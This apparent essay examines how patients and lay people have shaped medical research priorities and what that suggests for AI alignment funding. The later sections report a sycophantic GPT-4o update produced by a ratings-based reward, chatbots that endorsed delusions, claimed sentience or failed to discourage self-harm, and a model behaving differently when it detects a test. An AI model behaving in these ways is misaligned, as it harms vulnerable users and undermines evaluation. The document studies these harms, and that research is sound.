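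These are the charities' own accounts of their successes, and nobody can be sure what the charities would have funded otherwise. But the accounts are more convincing than a researcher's statement that a project fits a priority, because they describe particular decisions and why people made them. Another charity went further for a couple of years and required every application to its small-grants scheme to address a priority.

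None of the charities in the interviews had decided to fund only what was on its list. One reason is that patients can't ask for things they haven't heard of. The leader of a partnership on hearing loss said that questions about hearing aids had dominated its Top 10 because patients and clinicians knew about hearing aids, while researchers knew of alternatives still in development. Alignment has the same problem, since few members of the public could have proposed translating a model's internal activity into text before someone showed that it was possible.

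Whether priorities get studied may depend more on who controls the research than on who chose the priorities. In 2015 a network of children's emergency doctors in Britain and Ireland drew up research priorities without any patients or families. *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* reports that the network's studies have since addressed most of them. That is far more than the 17% in Tatum's analysis, although the network was reporting on itself and had a decade to do the work. Its members were listing questions for their own research programme, so some probably listed studies they already hoped to run, a possibility the paper acknowledges.

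### What grant mapping can and cannot show

Large public funders in Britain, Canada and the United States do not appear to report what share of their research addresses patients' priorities (Jessa, Zhang and colleagues, *Identifying Common Patient‐Oriented Priorities for Child and Adolescent Health Research and Care*, 2025). Outsiders have to work it out by mapping grants to those priorities.

The most thorough recent example covers childhood cancer in Britain. Bish, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance*, collected details of 452 studies that 30 funders had supported between January 2020 and July 2025, at a total cost of nearly £113 million. One researcher read the summaries and matched each study's main and secondary aims to the partnership's 23 priorities. A second researcher checked a random fifth of them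 and agreed in 88% of cases. Here is how the Top 10 fared:

| Priority | Among children's own top five? | Studies | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Effective and kinder treatments | No | 365 | £94.2 million |
| 2. Causes and prevention | Yes | 73 | £16.6 million |
| 3. Psychological, practical and financial support | No | 8 | £0.7 million |
| 4. Faster diagnosis and start of treatment | Yes | 15 | £2.6 million |
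| 5. Why children relapse | No | 44 | £9.6 million |
| 6. A better experience of hospital | Yes (first choice) | 0 | £0 |
| 7. Information for making decisions | No | 7 | £1.0 million |
| 8. Life after treatment | No | 14 | £1.8 million |
| 9. Treatment closer to home | Yes | 3 | £0.2 million |
| 10. Links with chronic fatigue and pain | No | 8 | £2.0 million |

Nobody had funded a study of the children's first choice, which was how to make hospital a better experience through things like better food, toys, internet access and open visiting. Four priorities outside the Top 10 also received no funding: the move to adult services, the emotional wellbeing of staff, the long-term effects of additional medicines such as antibiotics and painkillers, and the experience of living with a Hickman line, a tube that stays in a vein for months so that children need fewer needles.

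The first two priorities received the most money, but that doesn't show that setting the priorities led to the funding. Funders were paying for research on treatments and causes long before the partnership existed. The mapping also starts in January 2020, and the partnership only launched its first survey that year, so funders must have approved some of the matching grants before anyone had agreed on the priorities.

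The first priority is also extremely broad. It asks for effective treatments with fewer short-term and long-term effects, including for cancer that has returned, and almost any treatment study would seem to qualify. About 85% of the studies that matched it were pre-clinical, such as laboratory work on drug resistance, as were 75% of all 452 studies. Some of this work may eventually lead to kinder treatments. But a parent who asked for kinder treatment and a biologist who studies tumour cells may have different research in mind, and the mapping counts them as agreeing. All 452 studies matched at least one priority, so the full list of 23 would have given a funder no grounds to reject any of them.

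The sums in the table can't be added to find total spending, because a study could count towards several priorities. A £200,000 study of why leukaemia returns after treatment might count in full under both the first priority and the fifth. Priorities 1, 2 and 5 alone come to £120 million, more than the funders spent in total, and all 23 come to about £140 million. Bish and colleagues do not divide the cost of a study among its aims, so the figure for each priority includes money spent on the other aims of the studies that touched on it.

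The gaps are more informative than the matches, because loose matching makes a priority look better funded than it is. If even loose matching finds nothing, the priority is probably neglected. However, the mapping may have missed small charities, and it left out infrastructure grants. A hospital could also buy better food and toys without waiting for a study. Money is an imperfect measure too, since interviews with families cost much less than drug development. Even so, funding no studies of the children's first choice is a poor response to it.

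The partnership met 16 funders to discuss its results. What the funders thought they were funding largely matched what they thought they should fund. Bish and colleagues wondered whether the funders assumed that someone else was paying for the rest. Alignment funders could easily make the same assumption, because each sees mainly its own grants.

To find out whether a list of priorities changed funding, researchers need to map grants before and after it. The charity Marie Curie came close to doing this for palliative care. After its partnership published a list in 2015, the charity searched a national database of grants from 2014. The top priority, care outside normal working hours, was the second-worst funded of the Top 10, and four questions about bereavement had no funding. Marie Curie then invited proposals on the neglected subjects. It repeated the exercise in 2023 and found some new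 funding for its leading priorities, which by then numbered 11. Care outside working hours was still only ninth for direct funding. The list and the charity's call for proposals may have helped, but years later funding still bore little relation to the order of the priorities.

### Lay reviewers with votes on grants

Some American funders give lay people a vote on individual grants. The medical research programmes that the defence department runs at the direction of Congress have included lay reviewers, whom they call consumers, since the 1990s. In the breast cancer programme, these were women who had survived the disease and had experience of advocacy. Andejeski, Bisceglio and colleagues (2002), in *Quantitative Impact of Including Consumers in the Scientific Review*, examined the scores that 638 scientists and 85 lay reviewers gave to 2,190 proposals in the 1995 round. When they recalculated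 each proposal's score without the lay votes, it stayed the same for 76.2% of proposals. The lay votes had improved the score for 15.2% and worsened it for 8.6%. All but 13 of these changes were of 0.1, on a scale from 1.0 to 5.0.

This is partly because scientists far outnumbered lay reviewers. The 42 panels averaged about 15 scientists and two lay reviewers each. If all 15 scientists gave a proposal 2.0 and both lay reviewers gave it 3.0, the average would be 36 ÷ 17, or about 2.1, so a full point of disagreement would move the score by only 0.1. In practice, the two groups mostly gave similar scores.

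A change of 0.1 can still decide whether a proposal close to the cut-off is funded. The calculation also leaves out any influence lay reviewers had by persuading the scientists. If a survivor convinced them that patients would never agree to a trial, everyone's score would worsen and removing the survivor's vote would make no difference. The scientists might also have persuaded the survivor. About 84% of the scientists said afterwards that having lay reviewers was beneficial, but that doesn't show which proposals the lay reviewers affected.

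Lay members may have more influence at the programmes' second stage. According to CDMRP's *Consumer Involvement*, the first panel judges each application separately on its scientific merit, and a second panel of 8 to 18 scientists, clinicians and consumers compares them. Comparing applications means choosing between subjects, which is closer to setting an agenda. The programmes have kept this arrangement for three decades, and their contractor, GDIT (2026), was still recruiting lay reviewers in February 2026.

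PCORI, which funds studies comparing the treatments and care available to patients, gives lay people a much larger share of the votes. Fleurence, Forsythe and colleagues (2014), in *Engaging patients and stakeholders in research proposal review*, describe its first round, in November 2012. In the first phase, 363 scientists scored 480 applications. In the second, 59 scientists, 21 patients and 31 other stakeholders scored applications before and after meeting to discuss them. Only 13 of the 25 best-scoring applications after the second phase had been in the top 25 after the first. *Peer review of health research funding proposals*, a systematic review, takes this as a sign that patients and stakeholders influenced the decisions. They may have, but the second phase also had fewer scientists and added a discussion, and either change could have altered the ranking even without patients.

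Better evidence comes from a later study, *Scientist, Patient, and Stakeholder Roles in Research Application Review*, in which Forsythe, Frank and colleagues analysed 1,312 applications from 2013 to 2015. Scientists were a slight minority of the 535 reviewers (254, alongside 139 patients and 142 other stakeholders), but their ratings of technical merit before the discussion predicted everyone's final scores better than any other rating did. Applications were also more likely to win funding if patients had rated them highly for their potential to improve care. Patients may have caused that result, or they may have seen the same strengths that impressed the scientists. Most of the researchers worked for PCORI, and they had no comparison group of panels without patients.

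Technical merit probably should count for so much, because a badly designed study of an important question wastes money. Lay reviewers are limited more by having to vote on proposals that researchers have already written. If nobody proposes a study of children's experience of hospital, even a panel made up entirely of patients can't fund one. PCORI partly gets round this by publishing criteria that reward patient-centred research, which gives applicants a reason to propose it. But according to Jessa and colleagues, its annual budget is only about 1.3% of what the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, spends on research.

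### Money set aside for a list

A funder can avoid the shortage of proposals by reserving money for particular questions. NIHR now has a rolling call for studies that address James Lind Alliance priorities. Edinburgh Neuroscience's *NIHR James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships (rolling call)* describes a recent version, with four palliative care priorities chosen from a list that Marie Curie updated in 2025. They include helping people to die well at home and meeting the needs of those who live alone.

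There seem to be no published figures on what the call has funded. But NIHR has a similar call for evidence gaps that the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) finds when it writes treatment guidelines. NICE reports that this call attracted 80 applications and led to 16 studies worth £29 million. Experts identify most of those gaps, so the figures don't measure lay influence, but they do show that researchers will write proposals to fit a list when funding is attached.

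Even then, the funder decides what kind of study qualifies. The palliative care call comes from a programme that evaluates treatments and services, so it suggests research on interventions such as training for carers and new ways of delivering care. A family that wanted to know what dying at home is like might find that its question had become one about interventions. Some charities' calls have also drawn few good applications because hardly any researchers worked on the subject. A call in alignment would have the same problem if lay people chose a neglected topic, and the funder might first need to pay for training or small exploratory projects.

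Funders outside medicine have also asked the public before deciding how to spend money. In 2008 Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council held a public dialogue on nanotechnology for healthcare while preparing a call for proposals. At a series of workshops, members of the public tended to favour uses that would prevent disease or detect it early and leave people in control of their own health. They were warier of devices that would diagnose and treat a patient automatically. The council took these views into account when it decided what the call should cover.

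This was possible because the council commissioned the dialogue to help with a decision it had yet to make. But the public's influence was narrow, because the council had already committed the money to nanotechnology for healthcare. Participants could affect which uses came first but not move the money to, say, better home care.

In 2015 the organisers of the Dutch National Research Agenda invited everyone in the Netherlands to submit questions for science to answer, and they received about 11,700. Many came from researchers and organisations as well as ordinary citizens. Expert panels combined them into 140 broad questions, and the organisers linked these through 25 themes, or "routes". The Dutch Research Council has run grant competitions under the agenda since 2018, so this list did attract money.

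It is less clear that the public's questions changed what was funded. The 140 questions cover nearly all of science, and most researchers could find one that fitted work they already wanted to do. The competitions require teams to cross disciplines and work with partners outside universities, which has probably changed who works together more than what they study. A funder could check whether a draft list of priorities is too broad by comparing it with last year's grants. If nearly all of those grants match the list, the priorities will not affect the funder's decisions.

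## Does research with lay involvement produce better results?

Lay involvement could help researchers run a study better, for instance when patients rewrite a confusing information sheet so that more people agree to take part. It could also lead researchers to more useful questions. Better questions are the goal of involving lay people in setting a research agenda, but nearly all the measurements concern how well researchers run their studies. A trial can recruit enough patients even if its question is not useful, so these measurements don't show whether lay involvement leads to better questions.

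### Recruiting patients

The best evidence is on recruitment, because many trials struggle to find enough patients and recruitment is easy to count. *Impact of patient and public involvement on enrolment and retention* (Crocker, Ricci-Cabello and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 26 studies that compared enrolment or retention with and without lay involvement. In its main analysis, which combined the seven randomised studies of enrolment, lay involvement raised the odds that a patient would enrol by 16% on average (odds ratio 1.16, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.34).

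This effect is smaller than it may sound. Suppose 10% of the patients researchers approach normally enrol, which is about the average in these studies. The odds are then 10 to 90, or 0.111. Multiplying by 1.16 gives 0.129, and converting back to a percentage (0.129 ÷ 1.129) gives 11.4%. Involvement therefore adds 1.4 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 3.0. A trial that needs 500 patients could approach about 4,400 people instead of 5,000.

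Lay involvement may not account for all of this gain. In these studies, lay people mostly helped to write or present information for patients, often alongside doctors, graphic designers or other professionals. Only one of the seven studies tested lay involvement by itself. In that study, a focus group of Gulf War veterans edited an information sheet, and their edits had no significant effect on enrolment.

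The effect looked much larger when the people involved had lived experience of the condition. After Crocker and colleagues added 12 non-randomised studies, the odds ratio for enrolment was 3.14 with lived experience and 1.07 without it. If 10% of people would otherwise enrol, that means 26% would enrol with lived experience and just under 11% without it. But the comparison was exploratory, and all 12 non-randomised studies had a serious or critical risk of bias. They also tested more ambitious kinds of recruitment than the randomised studies did, which could explain some of the difference.

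Two of the non-randomised studies show how much can depend on local circumstances. In Arizona, members of Catholic churches, some of them at high risk of diabetes, designed and helped run a recruitment drive for a diabetes prevention trial among Mexican Americans. It worked far better than the researchers' own methods. In Michigan, churches tried to recruit African Americans with diabetes and did worse than the health system. The researchers suspected that people did not want others in their congregation to know about their illness.

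It is unknown whether lay involvement helps keep patients in a trial. Three randomised studies gave an odds ratio of 1.16 for retention, but the confidence interval ran from 0.33 to 4.14, so involvement could have made retention much better or much worse.

Patients might also be more willing to join a trial if they knew that other patients had helped to plan it. In a British survey, 44% of people said this would make them more likely to take part. Hughes-Morley, Hann and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of advertising patient and public involvement on trial recruitment*, tested the idea on 8,182 people with severe mental illness who were invited to a real trial. The researchers randomly chose some of 34 community mental health teams and sent those teams' patients an extra leaflet, with photographs and quotations from a patient and a carer who had worked on the trial. Of those sent the leaflet,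 4% enrolled, compared with 5.3% of the others. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.75 (0.53 to 1.07), so the leaflet probably didn't help and may have put some people off.

Some people may never have read the leaflet, and others may have thought that patients' involvement made the trial less professional. One comment afterwards was that the people in the photographs "do not look like me". Both groups were joining the same trial, which patients had helped to plan, so the result shows only the effect of advertising that involvement. But ten patients and two carers had attended the workshop that endorsed and helped to design the leaflet. Lay people, like researchers, can evidently misjudge what other lay people will respond to.

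Most alignment experiments recruit nobody, so better enrolment would help only in a few areas, such as studies of how chatbots affect vulnerable users.

### Other effects of involvement

Researchers have claimed many other benefits for involvement but have seldom measured them well. Lammons, Buffardi and Marks (2025), in *Measuring impacts of patient and public involvement and engagement (PPIE)*, examined 27 earlier reviews and found that studies often reported no effects of involvement. Those that reported effects were inconsistent about what they counted. The most common findings were about the people taking part, such as patients who felt more confident and researchers who understood patients better. Most studies had asked participants afterwards what had changed and had little other evidence to check the answers against.

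Someone who has given two years to a project has a motive to believe it was worthwhile. Neither the patient nor the researcher can know how the study would have turned out without the other. British evaluations have a similar gap because they have mostly looked at how involvement went, including harms such as frustration and emotional strain, rather than at specific outcomes.

There is some evidence on people's health, but it comes from health services. *The impact of patient advisors on healthcare outcomes* (Sharma, Knox and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 32 papers, half of them case studies without a formal evaluation. In the four most encouraging papers, all from one American group, a council of local people such as farmers and schoolteachers helped turn medical guidelines into public campaigns. Blood pressure control improved, and more people with asthma used preventive inhalers. These papers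 mostly compared people before and after a campaign, or people who had and hadn't come across it. The council was also spreading advice that doctors already trusted, which is a different task from choosing what to research.

There is almost no evidence about the effects of involving lay people in choosing the research question. Crocker and colleagues found no study of whether lay help in developing a trial's question affected enrolment or retention, though these effects would be fairly easy to measure. Asking a better question could have large benefits, but nobody has measured them.

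### From patients' questions to a trial

Without a comparative study, one can still trace a single question from the people who asked it to its answer. In March 2007 the asthma partnership ranked the benefits of breathing exercises seventh in its Top 10. Clinicians helped set that order, but the question came from patients, according to the James Lind Alliance's list of the suggestions it received. At least six other suggestions on the list, all from patients or carers, were about breathing exercises or the Buteyko method, a breathing technique.

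The James Lind Alliance's *Research activity following Asthma Treatment Uncertainty Priority Setting Exercise in 2007* (2010) records that the question had gone to NIHR's Health Technology Assessment programme by January 2010. The programme then paid for a trial that started in November 2011. Thomas, Bruton and colleagues published the full report, *A randomised controlled study of the effectiveness of breathing retraining exercises* (2017). Its authors include a patient representative and a staff member from the charity Asthma UK.

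The trial recruited 655 adults whose asthma still troubled them although they were taking medication. Researchers randomly assigned them to learn breathing exercises from a DVD and booklet, to learn the exercises in three sessions with a physiotherapist, or to continue with their usual care. Bruton, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Physiotherapy breathing retraining for asthma*, give the results after a year:

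| | DVD and booklet | Physiotherapist | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 261 | 132 | 262 |
| Average quality of life (1 to 7, higher is better) | 5.40 | 5.33 | 5.12 |
| Quality of life improved by a clinically important amount | 62% | 64% | 56% |
| At least one asthma attack | 9% | 11% | 15% |
| Cost of the training per patient | £2.85 | £83.45 | None |

Both kinds of training improved quality of life. After adjustment, the DVD group scored 0.28 points higher than the usual care group (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.44), similar to the benefit of adding some common asthma drugs. The difference in attacks could be due to chance. Lung function and airway inflammation did not improve, so the exercises seem to help people cope with asthma without changing the disease.

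The benefit is modest. For every 17 patients given the DVD, about one more had a clinically important improvement than with usual care. Bruton and colleagues also counted people who got worse, and put the figure at one in eight. Patients knew which group they were in and rated their own quality of life, so their expectations may have raised the scores. Only 10% of the people invited replied, and those who did may have been unusually open to breathing exercises.

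Still, patients asked a question and got a useful answer: a safe treatment that costs less than £3 helps a little. The choice of outcome mattered as much as the choice of topic. If the researchers had judged the exercises by lung function alone, they would have found no benefit. Alignment researchers face similar choices. A training method could improve a chatbot's score on a sycophancy test without helping users harmed by flattery. Those users might suggest a better measure.

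It is harder to say how much the partnership contributed. Researchers had already run smaller trials of breathing exercises, and a systematic review of them appeared in 2004. Stephen Holgate, an asthma specialist who later co-wrote the paper on the trial, had helped start the partnership, according to the James Lind Alliance's *Research priorities in Asthma* (2007). So some of the people who set the priorities were close to those who studied them. The partnership probably helped secure a large trial of an idea that had been tested only in small ones.

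The answer also took more than ten years, and it did not settle the matter. The follow-up paper *One year later* reports that the researchers put the programme online for free, while the health service still had too few physiotherapists with the skills to teach it in person. *Breathing Exercises as Adjunct Therapy in Adult Asthma* reports that a 2020 review that included the trial found possible benefits from breathing exercises, but rated the certainty of the evidence from moderate to very low depending on the outcome.

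People also tell this story because it went well. Most Top 10 priorities never lead to a funded study, and a few successes can't show whether patients' questions produce better results than researchers' questions on average.

### Commissioned and researcher-led trials

The nearest thing to a comparison across many trials is Hammond and Hay (2025), in *Quality and costs of commissioned vs. researcher-led NIHR research*. NIHR funds some trials through commissioning briefs and others that researchers propose themselves. Hammond and Hay expected researcher-led trials to be better and cheaper. They identified 82 randomised trials whose funding ended in 2017 or 2018, of which 30 were commissioned and 52 researcher-led. These are the averages for the 78 with published results:

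| | Commissioned | Researcher-led | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact factor of the journal | 40.8 | 111.2 | <0.001 |
| Online attention score | 116.8 | 223.8 | 0.05 |
| Citations relative to similar papers (1 is typical) | 4.4 | 8.0 | 0.06 |
| Total award | £1,429,913 | £1,353,034 | 0.59 |
| Award per participant | £11,271 | £4,425 | 0.08 |

The cost data don't establish that researcher-led trials are cheaper than commissioned ones. Hammond (2025) concluded that they were "less expensive overall and per participant" in a description of the dataset that appeared two months before the paper, but the published paper rightly drops that conclusion. The average awards differ by about £77,000, or 5%, which could easily be chance. The gap per participant looks large, but a few small, expensive trials could account for it, as the confidence interval for commissioned trials runs from £1,417 to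 £21,124.

The difference in journals is too large to be chance, but an impact factor measures how often researchers cite a journal, not how good a particular trial is. Commissioned trials may also cover neglected subjects that editors of leading journals find less interesting. Subject matter probably isn't the whole explanation, because researcher-led trials also scored higher, though less clearly, on the citation measure, which compares each paper with others in its own area.

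Hammond and Hay suggest that commissioned questions may be harder, that some briefs may be poor, and that researchers may be less motivated to answer someone else's question. They also worry that researchers who spot a flaw in a brief keep quiet because they want the money. An alignment funder that turned a lay panel's priorities into fixed briefs could have the same problem. It could reduce the risk by letting applicants propose changes to the question without losing marks, and asking the panel whether the new version still addresses its concern.

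Commissioned research is only a rough proxy for lay priorities, so none of this shows that lay people choose worse questions. NIHR commissions trials to meet health service needs, many of which are identified by clinicians, officials and reviewers of evidence. It also expects researchers who propose their own questions to involve patients. Lay people could therefore have influenced trials in both groups, and the comparison is between questions written by a funder and questions written by researchers.

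The outcome measures are also a problem, because citations and journal prestige reflect what other researchers find important. If patients and researchers disagree about which questions matter, these measures will tend to favour the researchers' questions, even when answering the patients' questions would help patients more.

### How to test lay-chosen questions

A funder could directly measure the value of lay-chosen questions if it planned the comparison before spending the money. Two panels, one made up only of researchers and one that included lay people, would set priorities for the same subject, with the same briefing and the same amount of time. The funder would then pay for the research each panel chose and compare the results. The trial in Quebec used a roughly similar design but compared only the priorities.

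The funder would set aside questions that both panels chose, since these can't show how the panels differ. It would then draw an equal number of questions at random from the rest of each list and offer the same budget for each. Several years later, judges who did not know which panel had chosen a question would assess whether the study gave a clear answer, whether anyone acted on it, and how much that helped the people affected. Researchers and lay people should score the studies separately, in case they disagree about what counts as a benefit. The judges would also have to count questions that attracted no applicants or led to failed studies. Otherwise a panel that chose impossible questions would be judged only on its few successes.

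The main obstacle to an experiment is the number of studies it would need. Suppose that 20% of the studies from the researchers' list changed practice, compared with 30% of those from the list that lay people helped to write. An experiment would need about 290 studies from each list to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At £1.4 million per study, roughly the average in Hammond and Hay's sample, it would cost about £800 million, more than half of NIHR's annual budget. If 50% of the studies from the list with lay input changed practice, about 40 from each list would be enough, at a cost of around £110 million.

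Alignment projects can be much cheaper and faster than clinical trials, and judges could ask whether a developer had changed a model or monitoring system because of the result. But the first round of the Alignment Project, with just over 60 projects, would still have been too small to reliably detect even the larger difference. A funder would have to combine several rounds or pay for many small exploratory studies. Asking researchers and lay people to rate the questions without knowing who chose them would be quicker, but it would show only which questions people prefer, not which lead to useful results.

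## What do lay people know that bears on alignment?

The medical evidence is relevant to alignment only if lay people know something useful about AI, as patients do about illness. Someone with asthma knows which symptoms disrupt their day and why they don't use their inhaler. Chatbot users may know just as much about how a chatbot affects them, but hardly any have examined a model's internals.

### How reports of harm reached OpenAI

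In March 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. These emails were one of the first warnings of psychological distress among users, although they looked like praise. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that Altman asked colleagues to look into them. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of such distress.

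On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. A small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company went with the users' apparent preference. After the full release, users complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, and it told one user, who had asked as a joke, that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business.

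Users therefore helped cause the problem and then exposed it. A thumbs-up records whether someone enjoyed one answer, so a company that collects only ratings will miss complaints that describe a pattern across many answers.

But researchers knew about sycophancy before users complained about it. One identified the risk in 2021, and Anthropic built a test for it in 2022. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tried its technology on questions about eating disorders and suicide in about 2020 and sometimes received disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". The users' complaints mainly made the problem more urgent. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and said that the use of ChatGPT for personal advice, which had not been a primary focus, would become a more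 meaningful part of its safety work.

Even then, other goals limited what OpenAI did. It went back to a version from March that was also too flattering, because an older one would have been worse at maths, science and coding. In August it released GPT-5, which was less flattering and pushed back against delusional ideas. Some users then complained that they had lost a friend, and by October Altman was ready to let ChatGPT be friendlier again. A panel of users at that time might have included both people whose marriages a chatbot had damaged and people who wanted the old chatbot back. OpenAI could not have decided whom to listen to from their experience alone.

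### From a support group to a research programme

Individual users had less success. Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, had a conversation of more than a million words in which ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical formula. According to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025), he repeatedly reported this to OpenAI's support staff, with excerpts, and received mostly generic replies, including advice on personalisation settings.

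Brooks helped found a support group, the Human Line Project. Its founder, Etienne Brisson, had started by messaging about 25 people who described similar experiences on Reddit. About ten replied, and Brisson told WAER (2026) that their accounts included six deaths or hospitalisations. By January 2026 the group had around 200 members (Michigan Public, 2026), and its moderators were putting willing members in touch with researchers and journalists.

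These people had chat logs that researchers badly needed. AI companies hold huge numbers of conversations, but outsiders can rarely study them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of whom came through the Human Line Project. The researchers used an AI model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. The chatbots implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message that expressed romantic interest as after other messages. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages, and the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56.4% of these cases.

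The logs came from nineteen people who came forward, so they can't show how common such conversations are, and the AI's labels matched the human majority only 77.9% of the time. But the logs were detailed enough to test other models. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took 589 excerpts from 18 users' logs and had newer models write the chatbot's next reply. GPT-4o showed behaviour such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be conscious at a rate of 50.3%, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. Newer models were not always better, though, and longer conversations made the replies worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the excerpts, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

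That result is the best example of what affected users have contributed. Earlier tests mostly used single questions or invented users. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a 2026 audit, used simulated conversations, for example, and one of its graders noted that a GPT-5 reply had redirected the user and reinforced the delusion in the same sentence. Real logs showed what happens over hundreds of messages. But the user's side of a logged conversation is fixed, so the researchers can't tell whether a better answer in the first week would have prevented the rest.

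The Human Line cases also prompted theoretical work. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model of how flattery could lead even a perfectly rational user to a false belief. Making chatbots stick to facts probably isn't enough to prevent these spirals. In the model, it reduces them but doesn't end them, presumably because a chatbot can still choose which facts to mention.

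Psychiatrists at King's College London analysed 185 reports from the Human Line Project's website in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026). Affected users submitted 95 of the reports, and relatives, partners, friends and others submitted 90. Clinicians found descriptions of delusions in 102. Of all the reports, 57% described isolation, 33% a relationship breakdown and 17% a job loss. Nobody verified the reports, and they can't show that chatbots caused the harm.

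Loss of insight, meaning that the person no longer recognised that something was wrong, appeared in 60% of the second-hand reports but only 22% of the first-hand ones. Relatives may have reported more severe cases. People in the middle of a delusion also often can't recognise it, which would explain why some of the early emails to Altman were so enthusiastic. A panel on this kind of harm would therefore need families as well as users, just as James Lind Alliance partnerships include carers.

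The Human Line Project chose the questions on its form before King's analysed the answers. The questions covered divorce, financial loss, arrest and the loss of a home or custody of a child. DelusionEval scores what a chatbot writes, so a developer could improve that score without knowing whether fewer people were losing their jobs or families. As in the asthma trial, affected people may be most useful in choosing which outcome to measure.

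In most of this research, though, users supplied the data and researchers chose the questions. Funding did follow in December 2025, when OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offered up to $2 million for independent research, with particular interest in teams that combined technical researchers with mental health experts or people with lived experience. The call drew more than 1,000 applications, which OpenAI's own researchers and experts judged. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) committed another $5 million in September 2026.

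The first call came about seven months after the failed update, much faster than most medical priorities attract money. But the users, like the AIDS activists, had public pressure on their side, which a Top 10 list rarely has. By then OpenAI was facing five wrongful death lawsuits, and the *New York Times* had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. The users' success is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat recommendations from a panel without such pressure.

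### Accuracy and explanations

Lay people can also judge trade-offs, even if they have never experienced a harm. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries, held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019, that considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions if doing so made the systems less accurate. The organisers chose 36 jurors from 451 applicants to resemble the population of England in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. Each jury of 18 met for five days, and each juror received £500. The jurors questioned expert witnesses, some neutral and some arguing for a position, and an independent panel checked the materials for bias.

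The jurors compared three imaginary systems. One explained its reasoning fully but was less accurate than a human expert. Another matched the expert and gave a partial explanation. The last was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation. After discussing each use, the jurors voted in secret:

| Use of AI | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation, as accurate as an expert | No explanation, most accurate |
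|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the stroke and kidney cases, most jurors thought a correct decision mattered far more than knowing the reasons for it. They wanted explanations for job applicants and offenders, who could use them to do better next time, and they worried more about biased data in those cases. Doctors may see medical AI differently. In a survey that van der Veer and colleagues cite, 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, although they were not asked to give up accuracy for it.

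The exact votes deserve some caution. In the recruitment case, Manchester's jurors split evenly, six for each system, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose the partial explanation. The choice of witnesses could also have affected the contrast between medicine and the other two fields. The medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney, but the witnesses on recruitment and criminal justice were people who would use the systems rather than be judged by them. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* reports the same general preference for accuracy in a larger survey experiment, in which participants used a slider to trade accuracy against interpretability.

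The juries' verdicts don't show that funders should spend less on interpretability, because the organisers gave the jurors reliable accuracy figures for each system. Alignment researchers look inside models partly because they can't rely on test results, since a model that detects a test may behave differently afterwards. Even a patient who cares only about a correct diagnosis, and never reads an explanation, has good reason to want researchers to find hidden faults.

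The votes are more useful for choosing between types of interpretability research. For medical systems, they support methods that help developers find errors over methods that give each patient a readable explanation. For recruitment and criminal justice, they support spending more on explanations for the people affected. However, the jurors had to accept the trade-off as given, and nobody asked them how much research into removing it would be worth.

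A jury could consider a trade-off closer to alignment. Suppose a company could keep its model's reasoning readable, but the model would then solve 5% fewer problems. Experts would have to estimate the loss in performance and how many dangerous actions a monitor would catch. The jury could then judge whether the extra safety was worth the loss, which is the sort of question these juries answered. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office helped to pay for the juries and used their findings in its guidance on explaining AI decisions.

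### Knowledge from workplaces

Teachers, nurses and payroll clerks know how their work is really done, including which shortcuts people take and which mistakes cause the most trouble. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) collected some of this knowledge from 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations. The workers welcomed automation for 46.1% of the tasks in the study, mainly repetitive work of little value. Their wishes often didn't match what 52 AI experts thought the technology could do.

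*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) asked 202 workers and 197 developers what traits an AI system should have when helping with particular tasks. Workers preferred systems that were straightforward, tolerant and practical. Developers put more emphasis on systems being polite, strict and imaginative. Ranjit and colleagues link the developers' emphasis on politeness to sycophancy, although a polite system can still tell people they are wrong. The developers came from an online survey pool and may not resemble the people who train models at AI companies.

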